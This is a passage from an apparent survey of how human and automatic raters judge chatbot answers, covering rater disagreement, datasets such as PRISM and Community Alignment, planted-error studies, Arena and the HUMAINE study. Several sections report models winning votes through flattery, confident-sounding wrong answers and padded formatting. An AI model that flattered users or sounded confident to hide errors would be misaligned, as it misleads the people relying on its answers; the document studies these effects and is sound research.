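Automatic judges may also do worse when people disagree. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human labels per item, rather than the usual three or four, on answers to 50 open-ended prompts. This gave them 18,750 scores for single answers and 12,500 preferences between pairs. They compared the average human judgments with ratings from 56 language models, six reward models and four LLM judges. The automatic ratings matched human judgments less well on the items that divided raters most and on answers of similar quality.

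Jiang and colleagues suspect that the drop occurs because models mostly learn from examples on which people agree. But part of it would occur even with a perfect judge, because human average scores are less precise where raters disagree. The average of 25 scores has a standard error of 0.1 if their standard deviation is 0.5, but 0.3 if it is 1.5. Correlations also tend to fall when answers are of similar quality, because their average scores vary less.

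In a simpler test, *Diverging Preferences* counted how often an LLM judge named a winner at all. On MultiPref, the judge named one in 73.1% of pairs where raters agreed on a winner and 73.8% of pairs where they diverged. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 64.6% and 57.3%. Whether the judge named a winner was therefore little or no sign of whether raters had diverged.

This can penalize a model for a reasonable policy, such as asking the user to clarify an unclear request. Zhang, Wang and colleagues inspected the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test that uses LLM judges, and found six in which one model had asked for clarification. The judging method marked that model down in five of the six.

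### Labels that keep the disagreement

The simplest remedy is to publish every vote with an anonymous code for each rater, so later researchers can see whether a 6–4 split reflects two groups or ten undecided people. Allowing ties and asking how strong each preference is also helps, because an even split can come from ten raters who see no difference or from two camps of five who disagree strongly.

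*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that links ratings to the people who gave them. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, first completed a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, many on values or controversial subjects. In the first turn, up to four models answered, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. The researchers told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length would affect the ratings less.

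Rankings changed with the participants and the subject. One model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and another rose seven among those from Africa. Kirk and colleagues also found that samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings, so some of these changes may be due to chance. In the US sample, even the most popular model would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown beside three random others, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

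Community Alignment, the newer dataset from Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta, is larger and less dependent on English. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement about the same answers, whereas PRISM has only one rater per prompt.

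The researchers also changed how they produced the answers. Raters cannot show that they prefer a religious reply if all the options are secular. In tests on everyday prompts, only 15% of sets of four answers sampled in the usual way included one expressing traditional values. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the share rose to 60%. Much of the disagreement missing from older datasets may be absent because raters never had the relevant choice.

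A reward model can also learn the spread of opinion. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one that predicts an average score and a variance for each answer, and uses them to estimate what share of raters would call a tie or prefer either answer slightly or strongly. Suppose the average gap between two answers' scores is 0.2 points. If the standard deviation of the gap is 0.3, the method predicts that 83% of raters will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie, while 26% will strongly prefer the first answer and 20% the second. An ordinary reward model would record a gap of 0.2 in both cases.

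On MultiPref, the new model and a standard Bradley-Terry reward model both chose the preferred answer 66% of the time. Given one divisive pair and one on which raters agreed, the new model would identify the divisive one about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the standard model. Guessing would give 50%, so the improvement is modest.

For leaderboards, Haghtalab and colleagues propose a single ranking that represents large minorities. In a list of the top k models, no more than 1/k of users should prefer the same excluded model to everything on the list. The three-model list for the divided population at the start of this section breaks this rule, because 40% of users prefer f to all three models and the limit is a third. In simulations based on Arena data, the usual ranking broke the rule for lists of four or five models when users within each group had similar tastes, while the proposed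 methods never did. However, the simulations assumed that users' tastes follow categories of prompts, and the methods need several carefully chosen comparisons from each user.

Publishing rankings by demographic group is easier, but age, sex and nationality may be poor predictors of what people prefer. The HUMAINE study found that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) found no rater characteristic with a clear effect of its own in two datasets of harmful-language labels. It looks more promising to group people by language or by what they use chatbots for.

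### When a personal ranking serves a personal bias

A ranking that follows one person's votes will also follow that person's prejudices and mistakes. Someone who enjoys flattery will get a list of flattering models, and someone who never checks the arithmetic may get models that give wrong answers confidently. Kirk and colleagues raise this problem, although they designed PRISM partly to support personalization. People may want things that are bad for them, such as chatbots that pretend to be human, or things that conflict with other people's interests, such as a chatbot that takes their side in a political argument.

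One reply is that developers can record a preference without having to satisfy it. Kirk and colleagues recommend being open about disagreements before deciding how to combine votes. Zhang, Milli and colleagues trained models toward particular values to test what models could learn from the data, but they do not advocate releasing models optimized for a single set of values. A developer could let users choose the length and tone of answers while keeping the same standards of accuracy and safety for everyone. PRISM's survey suggests that many people would accept this. On average, participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100, and they mostly agreed. They rated the importance of a chatbot sharing their values at 54 on average, and disagreed much more.

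An overall ranking can also be biased toward the majority. In PRISM's US sample, the whole population tended to like a model chosen by 100 white participants more than one chosen by a representative 100, but the white group's choice left non-white participants worse off.

Still, keeping standards of accuracy fixed requires knowing which votes express a taste and which contain a mistake. In the pancake example, keeping every vote does not show which rater accepted the missing milk and which never noticed it. Written explanations accompany 44% of the comparisons in Community Alignment. They can reveal the first rater's reasoning, but the second rater cannot mention an error they did not see.

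## The view that raters reward presentation because errors are hard to see

The rater who didn't notice the missing milk in the pancake recipe wanted a recipe that works but voted for one with a mistake. If preference labels record taste, that vote counts as much as any other. Researchers who worry about missed errors would call it a measurement error, because the rater would probably have voted differently after redoing the sum. They worry that such mistakes tend to favor answers that look right, which would bias a ranking, whereas random mistakes would only add noise.

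### Why errors go unnoticed

A rater can see an answer's length, headings and tone at a glance. Checking whether it is correct takes longer, because someone has to redo a sum, run a program or look up a date. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) argue that raters look for shortcuts, so they rely on fluent or complex language more than on facts they would have to check. The agreement among their own raters fits this account. When several people marked the same answers for errors, they agreed closely on whether a chatbot had refused to answer (0.94 on Gwet's AC1, another measure that corrects for chance), but less on whether it had a fact wrong (0.64).

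Paid raters also have little time. In this study, raters who looked for errors earned £0.60 per pair of answers, with median pay over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time a rater was supposed to read the prompt and both answers, check each answer against a list of possible errors, and look up facts on Wikipedia or Google.

A first impression can then affect how the rater judges everything else, which psychologists call the halo effect. Hosking and colleagues saw signs of it in their attention checks, where one of the two answers was a reply to a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often. They did so even though the same models had written the answers and the instructions said that a correct but irrelevant answer should pass on factuality. The researchers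 suspect that raters decided an answer was bad and then expected it to contain errors. Raters could likewise expect a polished answer to contain few errors.

Raters may also read confidence as knowledge. People often hedge when they are unsure, so a firm tone is a reasonable sign that a person knows the subject. It is a weaker sign with a chatbot, which can sound firm whether or not it is right. Raters may do this without knowing it, and research on choice blindness, in which people defend choices they did not make, gives some reason to doubt their explanations of their votes.

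### A simple model of missed errors

Suppose a correct but plain answer meets a wrong but polished one. A share d of raters notices the error, and all of them vote for the correct answer. The others choose the polished answer with probability s. The correct answer's share of the votes is

d + (1 − d)(1 − s)

If 20% of raters notice the error and vote for the correct answer, and the others choose the polished answer 70% of the time, the correct answer gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, or 44% of the votes. This puts it about 42 points behind on Arena's scale. The correct answer wins more than half the votes only if the share of raters who notice the error is above (s − 0.5)/s, where s is the rate at which the others choose the polished answer. With s at 70%, that threshold is about 29%.

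| Chance that a rater who misses the error picks the polished answer | Correct answer's votes if 20% notice | Gap in Arena points | Share who must notice for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | +70 | any |
| 60% | 52% | +14 | 17% |
| 70% | 44% | −42 | 29% |
| 80% | 36% | −100 | 38% |
| 90% | 28% | −164 | 44% |

In the first row, tastes differ but cancel out. Half the raters who miss the error prefer polished answers and half prefer plain ones, so s is 50% and the few who notice the error decide the result. In the other rows, the polished answer benefits from a preference that the raters share, which more votes would not remove. Statistical correction is an attempt to estimate that preference and subtract it.

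Two models usually differ in correctness on only some prompts. Imagine a plain model that is always right and a polished one that is wrong on 20% of prompts, with the other numbers as before. The plain model gets 44% of the votes on the prompts where the polished one is wrong and 30% on the rest, so it averages about 33% and ends up 125 points behind. If every rater noticed every error, the plain model would still get only 44% of all votes, because style would decide the 80% of prompts on which both models are right. Better checking would remove most of the gap in this example, but the less accurate model would still rank higher.

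The formula leaves out ties and raters who mistake the correct answer for the wrong one. It also treats d as unrelated to style. The polished answer in the pancake example made its error easier to find by showing its working, but a confident tone could make an error harder to find.

The most important assumption is that everyone who notices the error votes against it. Some people, like one of the raters in the pancake example, would notice it and choose the polished answer anyway. If 40% of raters notice an error but only half of them vote against it, while the rest vote like those who missed it, the result is the same as if 20% had noticed and all of them had voted against it. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart from the votes alone. Raters who missed the error made a mistake by their own standards, while those who saw it and did not mind expressed a preference. Evidence for the measurement-error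 view therefore has to come from studies in which researchers know where the errors are and preferably also ask raters whether they saw them.

### Answers with planted errors

Wu and Aji used answers with deliberate errors, so they knew where the errors were. They took 40 questions that needed no special expertise and had GPT-4 answer each one in 12 ways. An answer was correct or had one minor factual error, several minor ones, several major ones, spelling mistakes or grammatical mistakes, and GPT-4 wrote each of these six versions at about 100 words and about 50. The researchers then read all the answers and edited those that lacked the intended errors.

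Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, and major ones were false facts and bad advice. For a question about dealing with stress, one answer with minor errors recommended meditation guided by "a professional like John Zen". An answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Comparing every version with every other in both orders gave 5,280 comparisons. The crowd was 377 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who had completed over 5,000 tasks with a success rate of at least 99%. They had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. The experts all had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country and spent about two minutes on each comparison. GPT-4 also judged the answers, although it had written them.

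| Version | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Spelling mistakes, 100 words | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 |
| Grammatical mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |

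These ratings use the same scale as Arena scores, so we can use the gaps between them to estimate values for the model above. Among the 100-word answers, the crowd rated the correct version 66 points above the one with several major errors, which implies that the correct version would win 59% of the time. Assuming neither version had an advantage in style, we would expect that win rate if about 19% of workers noticed the errors and voted on them. The same calculation gives about 65% for the experts and 95% for GPT-4. For a single minor error, the estimates are only 5% for the crowd, 7% for the experts and 19% for GPT-4.

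The crowd's ratings also suggest a value of 67% for s, because the long correct version was 121 points above the short correct one and would therefore beat it 67% of the time. With s at 67% and d at 19%, the formula predicts that a short correct answer will beat a long, badly wrong one 46% of the time. The crowd's ratings imply 42%, so both figures are below half. Both rest on counting the preference for length as a matter of style, but Wu and Aji expected some preference for longer answers because level of detail was one of the criteria.

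Raters can spot language mistakes without outside knowledge, and the crowd penalized them about as much as false facts. It rated answers with grammatical mistakes at 1015 and answers with several major factual errors at 1025. The experts rated the ungrammatical answers 216 points higher than the factually wrong ones. GPT-4 rated them 90 points lower, even though it was much better than the crowd at telling correct answers from false ones.

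Some of the crowd's failures look more like inattention than difficulty. Workers could doubt that ten cups of coffee a day cures stress without looking it up. In these totals, a worker who clicked at random would count as having missed the error, and the very low agreement between the crowd and the experts suggests a lot of random clicking or something close to it. Random clicks pull every rating toward the middle, but they cannot put a wrong answer above a correct one, so where that happened, enough workers must have favored the wrong one.

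The expert figures are less certain because they come from only 200 comparisons, in which each version appeared about 33 times on average. Every rating started at 1000, and with so few comparisons some may not have moved as far from there as they should have.

Wu and Aji also asked workers to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. This comes closer to testing whether people overlook errors or forgive them, because a rater asked only about accuracy has no reason to ignore an error they noticed. Among the short answers, the crowd gave those with several major errors almost the same accuracy rating as the correct ones (955 and 963), while the experts clearly distinguished the two. Most workers who preferred long wrong answers were therefore probably not knowingly choosing detail over truth.

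In its written explanations, GPT-4 sometimes pointed out the errors in a long answer and still preferred it to a short correct one. Noticing an error did not always decide its verdict, contrary to the explanatory model's main assumption. The same could be true of some human experts, who did not have to explain their votes.

### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues studied ordinary errors that models made while summarizing news articles, writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions. In their first experiment, they collected 900 answers from four models and from human writers. One group of crowd workers marked each answer for ten kinds of error:

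- harmful content
- poor grammar or spelling
- acting like a person or offering to do things a chatbot cannot do
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring the requested format or length
- irrelevance
- factual errors
- misrepresenting information in the prompt
- self-contradiction

A different group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then fitted a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusals lowered scores the most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered them much less. The four rarest kinds of error had no weight in the regression, but each occurred in less than 1% of answers, so the experiment could not show whether raters cared about them.

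The low weight on factual errors is hard to interpret because the people who marked the errors were crowd workers too. If they missed many errors and wrongly marked some correct answers, the regression would underestimate how much real errors matter to people. To address this problem, the researchers checked a sample of answers themselves in the second experiment.

In that experiment, researchers gave five models one of four hidden instructions, which were to be authoritative and persuasive, to be cautious and uncertain, to use complex language, or to use simple language. The models produced 1,500 answers, some without any of these instructions. Separate groups of crowd workers scored the answers' quality, marked their errors, and rated how assertive and complex they sounded. Because the instructions could change how many errors the models made, the researchers also checked 300 answers themselves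 for comparison.

The table shows the share of answers that the crowd and the researchers marked as factually wrong, leaving out refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Crowd | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The researchers found the most errors in the confident answers, where the crowd found the fewest. If every answer the crowd marked as wrong really was wrong, the crowd caught about 9% of the wrong answers with a confident tone, 21% of those with no tone instruction and 57% of those with a cautious tone. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may explain why they had fewer errors.

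These crowd figures combine the marks of four raters by majority, so they can leave out errors that only one rater caught. If raters noticed errors independently, the combined figures would correspond to about 19%, 30% and 55% for a single rater. With the first two of these rates in the model and s still at 70%, the correct answer gets 43% of the votes against a confident wrong answer and 51% against an ordinary wrong one. In this calculation, a confident tone is enough to turn a wrong answer's narrow loss into a win, even if raters have no extra liking for the tone itself.

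The evidence behind these percentages is thin. The 300 checked answers covered five versions, about 60 each, so the 24.6% represents roughly 14 wrong answers and the 12.5% about six. The researchers also acknowledge that their own marks were not strictly unbiased. But the same pattern appears in errors that raters can find without outside knowledge. Among the confident answers, the crowd marked 2.6% as misrepresenting the prompt and the researchers marked 19.3%. For repetition, the figures were 1.2% and 10.5%. Raters could have found both kinds of error by rereading the page, so the effort of looking up facts cannot be the whole explanation. A favorable first impression or haste would better explain why they missed these errors.

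Complex language did not have the same effect on factual errors. The crowd and the researchers both found slightly fewer errors in the complex answers than in the simple ones. The crowd marked 4.4% of the complex answers and 5.1% of the simple ones as wrong, and the researchers marked 18.6% and 25.0%. This counts against a broad claim that raters trust anything that sounds impressive.

Quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Hosking and colleagues note that the cause could run in either direction, because people may see a good answer as more assertive. The researchers also used instructions to vary the tone, which gives slightly better evidence. Answers written to sound confident scored slightly higher than those with no instruction, and cautious ones scored lowest. But the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and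 raters had good reason to dislike refusals.

Another result suggests that people care about errors when they look for them. The workers who marked errors also gave each answer an overall score, and these scores followed the errors more closely than scores from people who had not been asked to mark errors. We would expect this if ordinary raters overlook errors that they would otherwise count against an answer. But asking about errors may also have changed what raters thought was important, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

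The answers came from 2023 models such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, which were much less accurate than current ones. Raters of current models would have fewer errors to miss, but the remaining errors may be harder to spot. Arena's *Factuality in the Arena* (July 2026) used AI search agents to check more than 1.3 million claims from ordinary Arena conversations and found that 87% were true. Answers contained five claims on average. If false claims were spread independently, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one. False claims probably cluster in certain answers, so the real share is likely to be lower, but voters would still see false claims often.

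### How much errors cost an answer on Arena

Arena voters may care more about the answers than paid workers do, since the questions are their own. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examines about 5,200 Arena comparisons in which the voter picked a winner. GPT-4-Turbo rated both answers on 29 properties, such as friendliness, clarity and number of errors, and a regression estimated how each property affected the voter's choice. The result for each property is the probability that people prefer an answer that is better on that property alone, so 50% means the property makes no difference.

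| Advantage over the other answer | Human voters | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| Fewer moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Fewer severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% |

Voters barely responded to minor and moderate errors. Their response to severe errors matches the model's prediction if about 26% of voters noticed them and the rest split evenly. That share is close to the rough estimates from the other two studies, although the studies used different voters, prompts and definitions of an error, and some of the similarity may be luck.

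The comparison with GPT-4-Turbo is less fair than it looks, because GPT-4-Turbo both judged the answers and labeled which ones contained errors. If it missed an error, that error would not appear in the data or affect its verdict, and a human who voted against the answer because of the error would seem to have some other reason. Four of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with 85% of the errors GPT-4-Turbo had marked. Any errors it marked wrongly would also make voters look less sensitive to errors than they are.

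The small effect of minor errors does not by itself show that voters missed them. Voters may have noticed the errors and not minded, since a slightly wrong date may not matter to someone who wants a general explanation. Severe errors are both easier to notice and more harmful, so voters would respond to them more under either explanation.

Voters clearly disliked answers that admitted the model's limits, particularly in conversation and in response to unsafe requests. They also preferred answers that supported their stated opinions and gave little credit to answers that corrected a mistake in the question. These results fit the idea that people read confidence as knowledge, but there is also a simpler explanation: an answer that admits the model can't help is often unhelpful, and users can dislike it for that reason without mistaking confidence for knowledge.

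### Surge AI's attack on LMArena

Surge AI, a company that sells human labeling, made the harshest version of this argument in a December 2025 post first titled *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, using Chatbot Arena's name at the time. The company claims that visitors skim two answers for two seconds and click their favorite, and that a model can therefore climb the leaderboard by writing longer answers with bold headings, bullet points and emojis.

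Surge AI reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer claimed that Dorothy says a certain line in *The Wizard of Oz* when she first sees the Emerald City. The losing answer correctly placed the line at her arrival in Oz. In another, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch pan. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so at equal depth the rectangular pan holds almost twice as much batter. A voter would need some knowledge of the film to catch the Oz error, but could have caught the cake error with a short calculation.

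Both examples show how a wrong answer can win, but not how often this happens. The post's heading for the review is "52% Wrong", but a vote is not wrong just because a reviewer disagrees with it. Two equally careful people would disagree almost as often, in 48% of cases, if each independently preferred the stronger model's answer 60% of the time. Interpreting the 52% also requires knowing how Surge AI chose the votes, whether they included ties and who reviewed them, which the main text of the post does not explain.

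The figure is also far above the 17% to 27% of cases in which Chiang and colleagues' graduate students disagreed with Arena voters. Those battles paired unequal models, which made agreement easier, so the disagreement rate could be higher among today's closely matched models. But the low disagreement in those battles is hard to reconcile with the claim that voters in general are not even trying.

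Surge AI has a commercial interest in the argument, since it sells the paid labeling that it presents as more rigorous than volunteers' votes. Its criticism that nobody removes voters who repeatedly miss errors is still reasonable. But pay alone does not solve the problem. The workers in Wu and Aji's study were paid, had excellent records and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting, yet many still chose badly wrong answers.

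LMArena does not seem to have published a direct reply. In an earlier post introducing the company, it argued that its votes were high quality because people voted out of genuine interest, on their own prompts, and with no pressure to vote if they were unsure. It also claimed that its voters included experts "you can't hire through labeling firms". Someone who asks about their own field may catch errors that a paid worker would miss, but a voter can be interested in an answer without knowing whether it is true.

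In *Factuality in the Arena*, Arena acknowledged that checking facts by hand is slow, so votes may not always reflect whether an answer is correct. It introduced an optional ranking that gives factual accuracy a weight of 25%. Across models, it found only a weak positive correlation between scores from human votes and scores for factuality, and called the two "largely orthogonal", meaning nearly unrelated.

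Missed errors could produce such a weak correlation, but so could other causes. A model that rarely makes definite claims will make few false ones, and users may dislike it because it is unhelpful. The roughly 130,000 ordinary Arena battles that the company audited could be used for a more direct test, by counting how often voters chose the answer with more false claims and checking whether they did so more often when that answer was longer or better formatted.

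In the same post, Arena argues that "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", because a chatbot has to communicate well. It is more concerned about style that hides errors.

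## The view that presentation is part of what readers want

People ask chatbots for answers they can read and use. A cook can reasonably prefer a list of ingredients to a single line of numbers. On this view, a vote for the clearer or friendlier answer correctly records what the voter wanted, and a test of human preference should count it.

This view fits best where no correct answer exists. In Latent Space's *In the Arena*, a 2024 podcast interview with the two leads of Chatbot Arena, Wei-Lin Chiang gave the example of an email. There is no reference email to compare it with, so someone has to choose the version they prefer. A reader who finds one version too stiff to send has found a real fault in it, even if every statement in it is true.

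Anastasios Angelopoulos, the other lead, agreed in the interview that people are biased in various ways, but he was not sure whether that was good or bad. The team preferred to collect votes as people cast them and analyze the effect of style afterward. At the time, the leaderboard offered style control as an optional view, which removes the estimated effect of length and formatting from the scores. When a host was surprised that it was not the default, Angelopoulos replied that making it the default would introduce the team's own opinion, and asked "why should our opinion be the one?" The host answered that having no opinion is also an opinion. He had a point, since counting style in the scores is also a choice about what to reward.

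In the LMSYS post on style, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang write that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. A confounder is a factor that affects both the thing studied and the outcome, and so distorts the apparent link between them. For example, votes that a model wins with clear headings distort a ranking meant to show which model is most accurate, but they belong in a ranking meant to show which model people would rather use.

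Arena describes its mission as "truthful and scientific evaluation" that is "grounded in real-world uses", which could cover both purposes. In a 2025 reply to criticism of private testing on the site, it claimed that any sizeable gain in score must come from substantial improvements to the model. That claim holds only if better presentation counts as an improvement, because a change of tone or layout can also win votes.

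The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA, mainly for French speakers. Unpaid visitors, who don't need an account, had cast more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) list several known biases in preference data, including preferences for flattery, length and formatting, and too much weight on how an answer begins. They write that many of these effects "reflect underlying human judgment tendencies rather than annotation errors", which makes them hard to remove while collecting votes. They also find it hard to separate a bias toward long, confident or emoji-filled answers from what users genuinely prefer.

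This remark supports only part of the view, because a common human tendency can lead people to choose an answer they would reject after checking it. Termignon and colleagues themselves call these effects biases, and they warn that some voters may not read both answers carefully. They also suspect that faster answers win votes. Users have good reason to value speed, but a slow answer can be just as well written, so even a sincere preference may reflect something a ranking is not supposed to measure.

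### Creative writing

In a poem or a short story, style is much of the substance. One prompt in WritingPreferenceBench, a test of judgments about writing, asks for a poem about a grandmother's old refrigerator, which no longer cools and now serves as a cupboard. Two poems could both meet this request without errors, yet one could be much better because of its images and rhythm.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) built the test from 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. The genres range from fiction and poetry to advertising and product reviews. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of them for serious language errors, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the prompt. Eleven trained annotators then scored texts from 0 to 3, where 1 meant formulaic, 2 meant competent but predictable and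 3 meant creative enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

Good style depends heavily on the task. For example, the scoring guidelines give only 1 point to text that follows a rigid template, such as a subheading on every paragraph, but the same subheadings could help a reader find a step in a long set of instructions.

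Most automatic judges did poorly on these pairs. Four ordinary reward models, which output a score directly, picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, and 14 general-purpose LLM judges averaged 53.9%. Guessing would give 50%. The best result was 81.8% on the English texts, from a reward model that writes out its reasoning before it judges, but the three models of this kind averaged about 65% across both languages. Two of the ordinary reward models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error in the paper.

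Ying and colleagues conclude that current training mainly teaches reward models to detect errors, not to recognize good writing. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the paper describes the pairs as matched for length. The medians were closer, at 962 and 792, so a minority of very long texts accounts for much of the gap. Annotators may have been choosing fuller stories or just greater length.

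The benchmark also provides little evidence of how often expert readers agree on style. If three annotators each pick a winner, at least two must agree, so the required gap in scores is the main filter for doubtful pairs. The researchers discarded the pairs that failed these conditions, so the remaining ones overstate agreement.

### The HUMAINE study

HUMAINE, a study run by Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, offers broader evidence on whether people reward style at the expense of substance. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the method. Participants in the UK and the US earn £9 an hour, choose their own topic and send each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns, they compare the models on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust, ethics and safety.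 They also pick an overall winner or call a tie. The median session takes about 15 minutes.

By June 2026, the study covered 51 models and 23,707 people, who had cast 50,769 votes that named a winner, according to Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*. To find out what won those votes, Prolific used language models to score the conversations on features such as wordiness, flattery and how far the answers achieved the user's goal.

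Prolific reports each feature's effect as an odds ratio. An answer with a 50% chance of winning has odds of 1, and a ratio of 1.33 raises those odds to 1.33, which is a 57% chance. A ratio below 1 means that answers with more of the feature tend to lose. Each ratio in the table is for an advantage of one standard deviation, a measure of how much the gap between two answers typically varies. The percentages are the chance of winning an otherwise even contest with that advantage.

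| Feature on which an answer scores higher | Pooled odds ratio | Within-model odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 (60%) | 1.28 (56%) |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 (57%) | 1.12 (53%) |
| Verbosity | 0.94 (48%) | 0.96 (49%) |

The pooled ratio combines all the votes, regardless of which models were competing. If one model gives better answers than its rivals and also praises users more, it will often win because of its answers, and praise will seem to win votes even if nobody cares about it. The within-model ratio uses the Bradley-Terry model to adjust for each model's overall strength. It estimates whether a more flattering answer is more likely to win when the same two models are compared.

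Controlling for model strength removes about 60% of the pooled effect of flattery, measured in log-odds. This suggests that models with more wins also tended to get higher flattery scores, which is hard to reconcile with Prolific's statement that the models that lean on flattery are near the bottom of the ranking. Prolific attributes the removed part to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but if weak models flattered most, flattery would often accompany defeat, and the pooled ratio would be lower than the within-model one.

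More verbose answers did not win in HUMAINE. Longer answers tend to do better on Chatbot Arena, though the two projects measure length differently. HUMAINE participants praised some models for thorough answers and complained about "walls of text" from the same models. They seem to have wanted more information without more padding.

Prolific also counted "taste wins", in which the more effective answer won without relying on length or flattery, and "cheap wins", in which a less effective answer won while being more verbose or flattering. Taste wins outnumbered cheap wins by 2.49 to 1, so the more effective answer won about 71% of the contests in these two categories.

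The lead of taste wins over cheap wins seems to be shrinking, from about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 to about 6 in 2026. Meanwhile, the share of contests decided on surface qualities has risen from 6.6% toward 9%. If those contests are the cheap wins, taste wins fell from about 17% of all contests to 15%, and their ratio to cheap wins fell from about 2.5 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. The other three quarters of contests fit neither category.

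This could happen without any change in voters' tastes. When two answers are equally effective, something else has to decide the vote, and such pairs become more common as models converge. Prolific found that newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

So far, style has had little effect on HUMAINE's overall ranking. When Prolific removed the estimated effects of flattery, length and unfounded confidence, the new ranking had a 0.99 correlation with the old one. Some leading models still moved. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fifth to tenth, and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from ninth to sixth.

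Whether substance beat style also depends on which of the two engagement counts as. Genuine engagement with the user had a within-model odds ratio of 1.31, slightly above the 1.28 for achieving the user's goal. Prolific counts engagement as part of quality, but it is partly a matter of tone. Anyone who classed it as style would conclude that style mattered about as much as substance. Reasoning models got top marks for helpfulness and completeness but ranked in the bottom half for preference, because their answers seemed careful and clinical. Prolific treats this as a gap between correctness and preference. Someone who values presentation could reply that a clinical tone is a fault, which marks for completeness don't measure.

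### How far the HUMAINE results can be trusted

Nobody checked the facts in these conversations. Petrova and colleagues published the instructions they gave GPT-4.1 for scoring goal achievement from 1 to 5. A conversation got a 4 if the user's stated goal was clearly accomplished, and a 1 if the user gave up or said that the model had failed. GPT-4.1 gave 92.6% of conversations a 4 or 5. The pancake recipe with too little milk would probably score well, because the user asked for six portions and had no complaints.

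If Prolific scored the June data in a similar way, the "more effective" answer was the one that appeared to accomplish more. The 2.49 to 1 result is good evidence that people usually prefer useful-looking answers to padded or flattering ones, but it does not show how often they prefer correct answers to wrong ones. That matters because health was the most common subject in the March data, at 12.9% of conversations.

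The participants may have had little basis for judging reliability either. They called a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be about equally safe, or that ordinary conversations rarely reveal the differences.

The scores also leave many choices unexplained. Prolific could predict which answer a person would pick only about 66% of the time. Asking a language model to read both answers and name the winner changed that accuracy by about one percentage point, even when the researchers showed it the participant's past reasoning. The remaining votes may reflect qualities that the scores miss, or people may choose differently on different days. Prolific has not yet tested this by having the same people repeat the same comparisons.

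Prolific links this limit to the finding that a single overall impression accounts for 65% of the variation in participants' five ratings. The two numbers are not comparable, because random guessing would predict 50% of the votes but explain none of the variation. The 65% does indicate that people who liked a model overall tended to rate it higher on everything. For them, good presentation and good content may really go together, or they may give a pleasant answer credit for accuracy it lacks.

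In about 17% of votes, participants preferred the losing model on at least one of the four dimensions. In those votes, they rated their likelihood of using the winner again at 4.27 out of 5, compared with 4.52 when the winner was better on nearly everything.

Demographics explained little of how individuals judged. The estimate of about 1% rests partly on an indirect measure, how much people wrote in optional comments. But Prolific also found that demographic groups differed by only about one percentage point in how often they showed each pattern of judgment. Such small differences can still reorder closely matched models. In the March data, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over.

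Prolific sells access to ordinary people, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they judge well. Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in showing that they don't, concluded that volunteer voters judge poorly.

### Which kinds of style deserve votes

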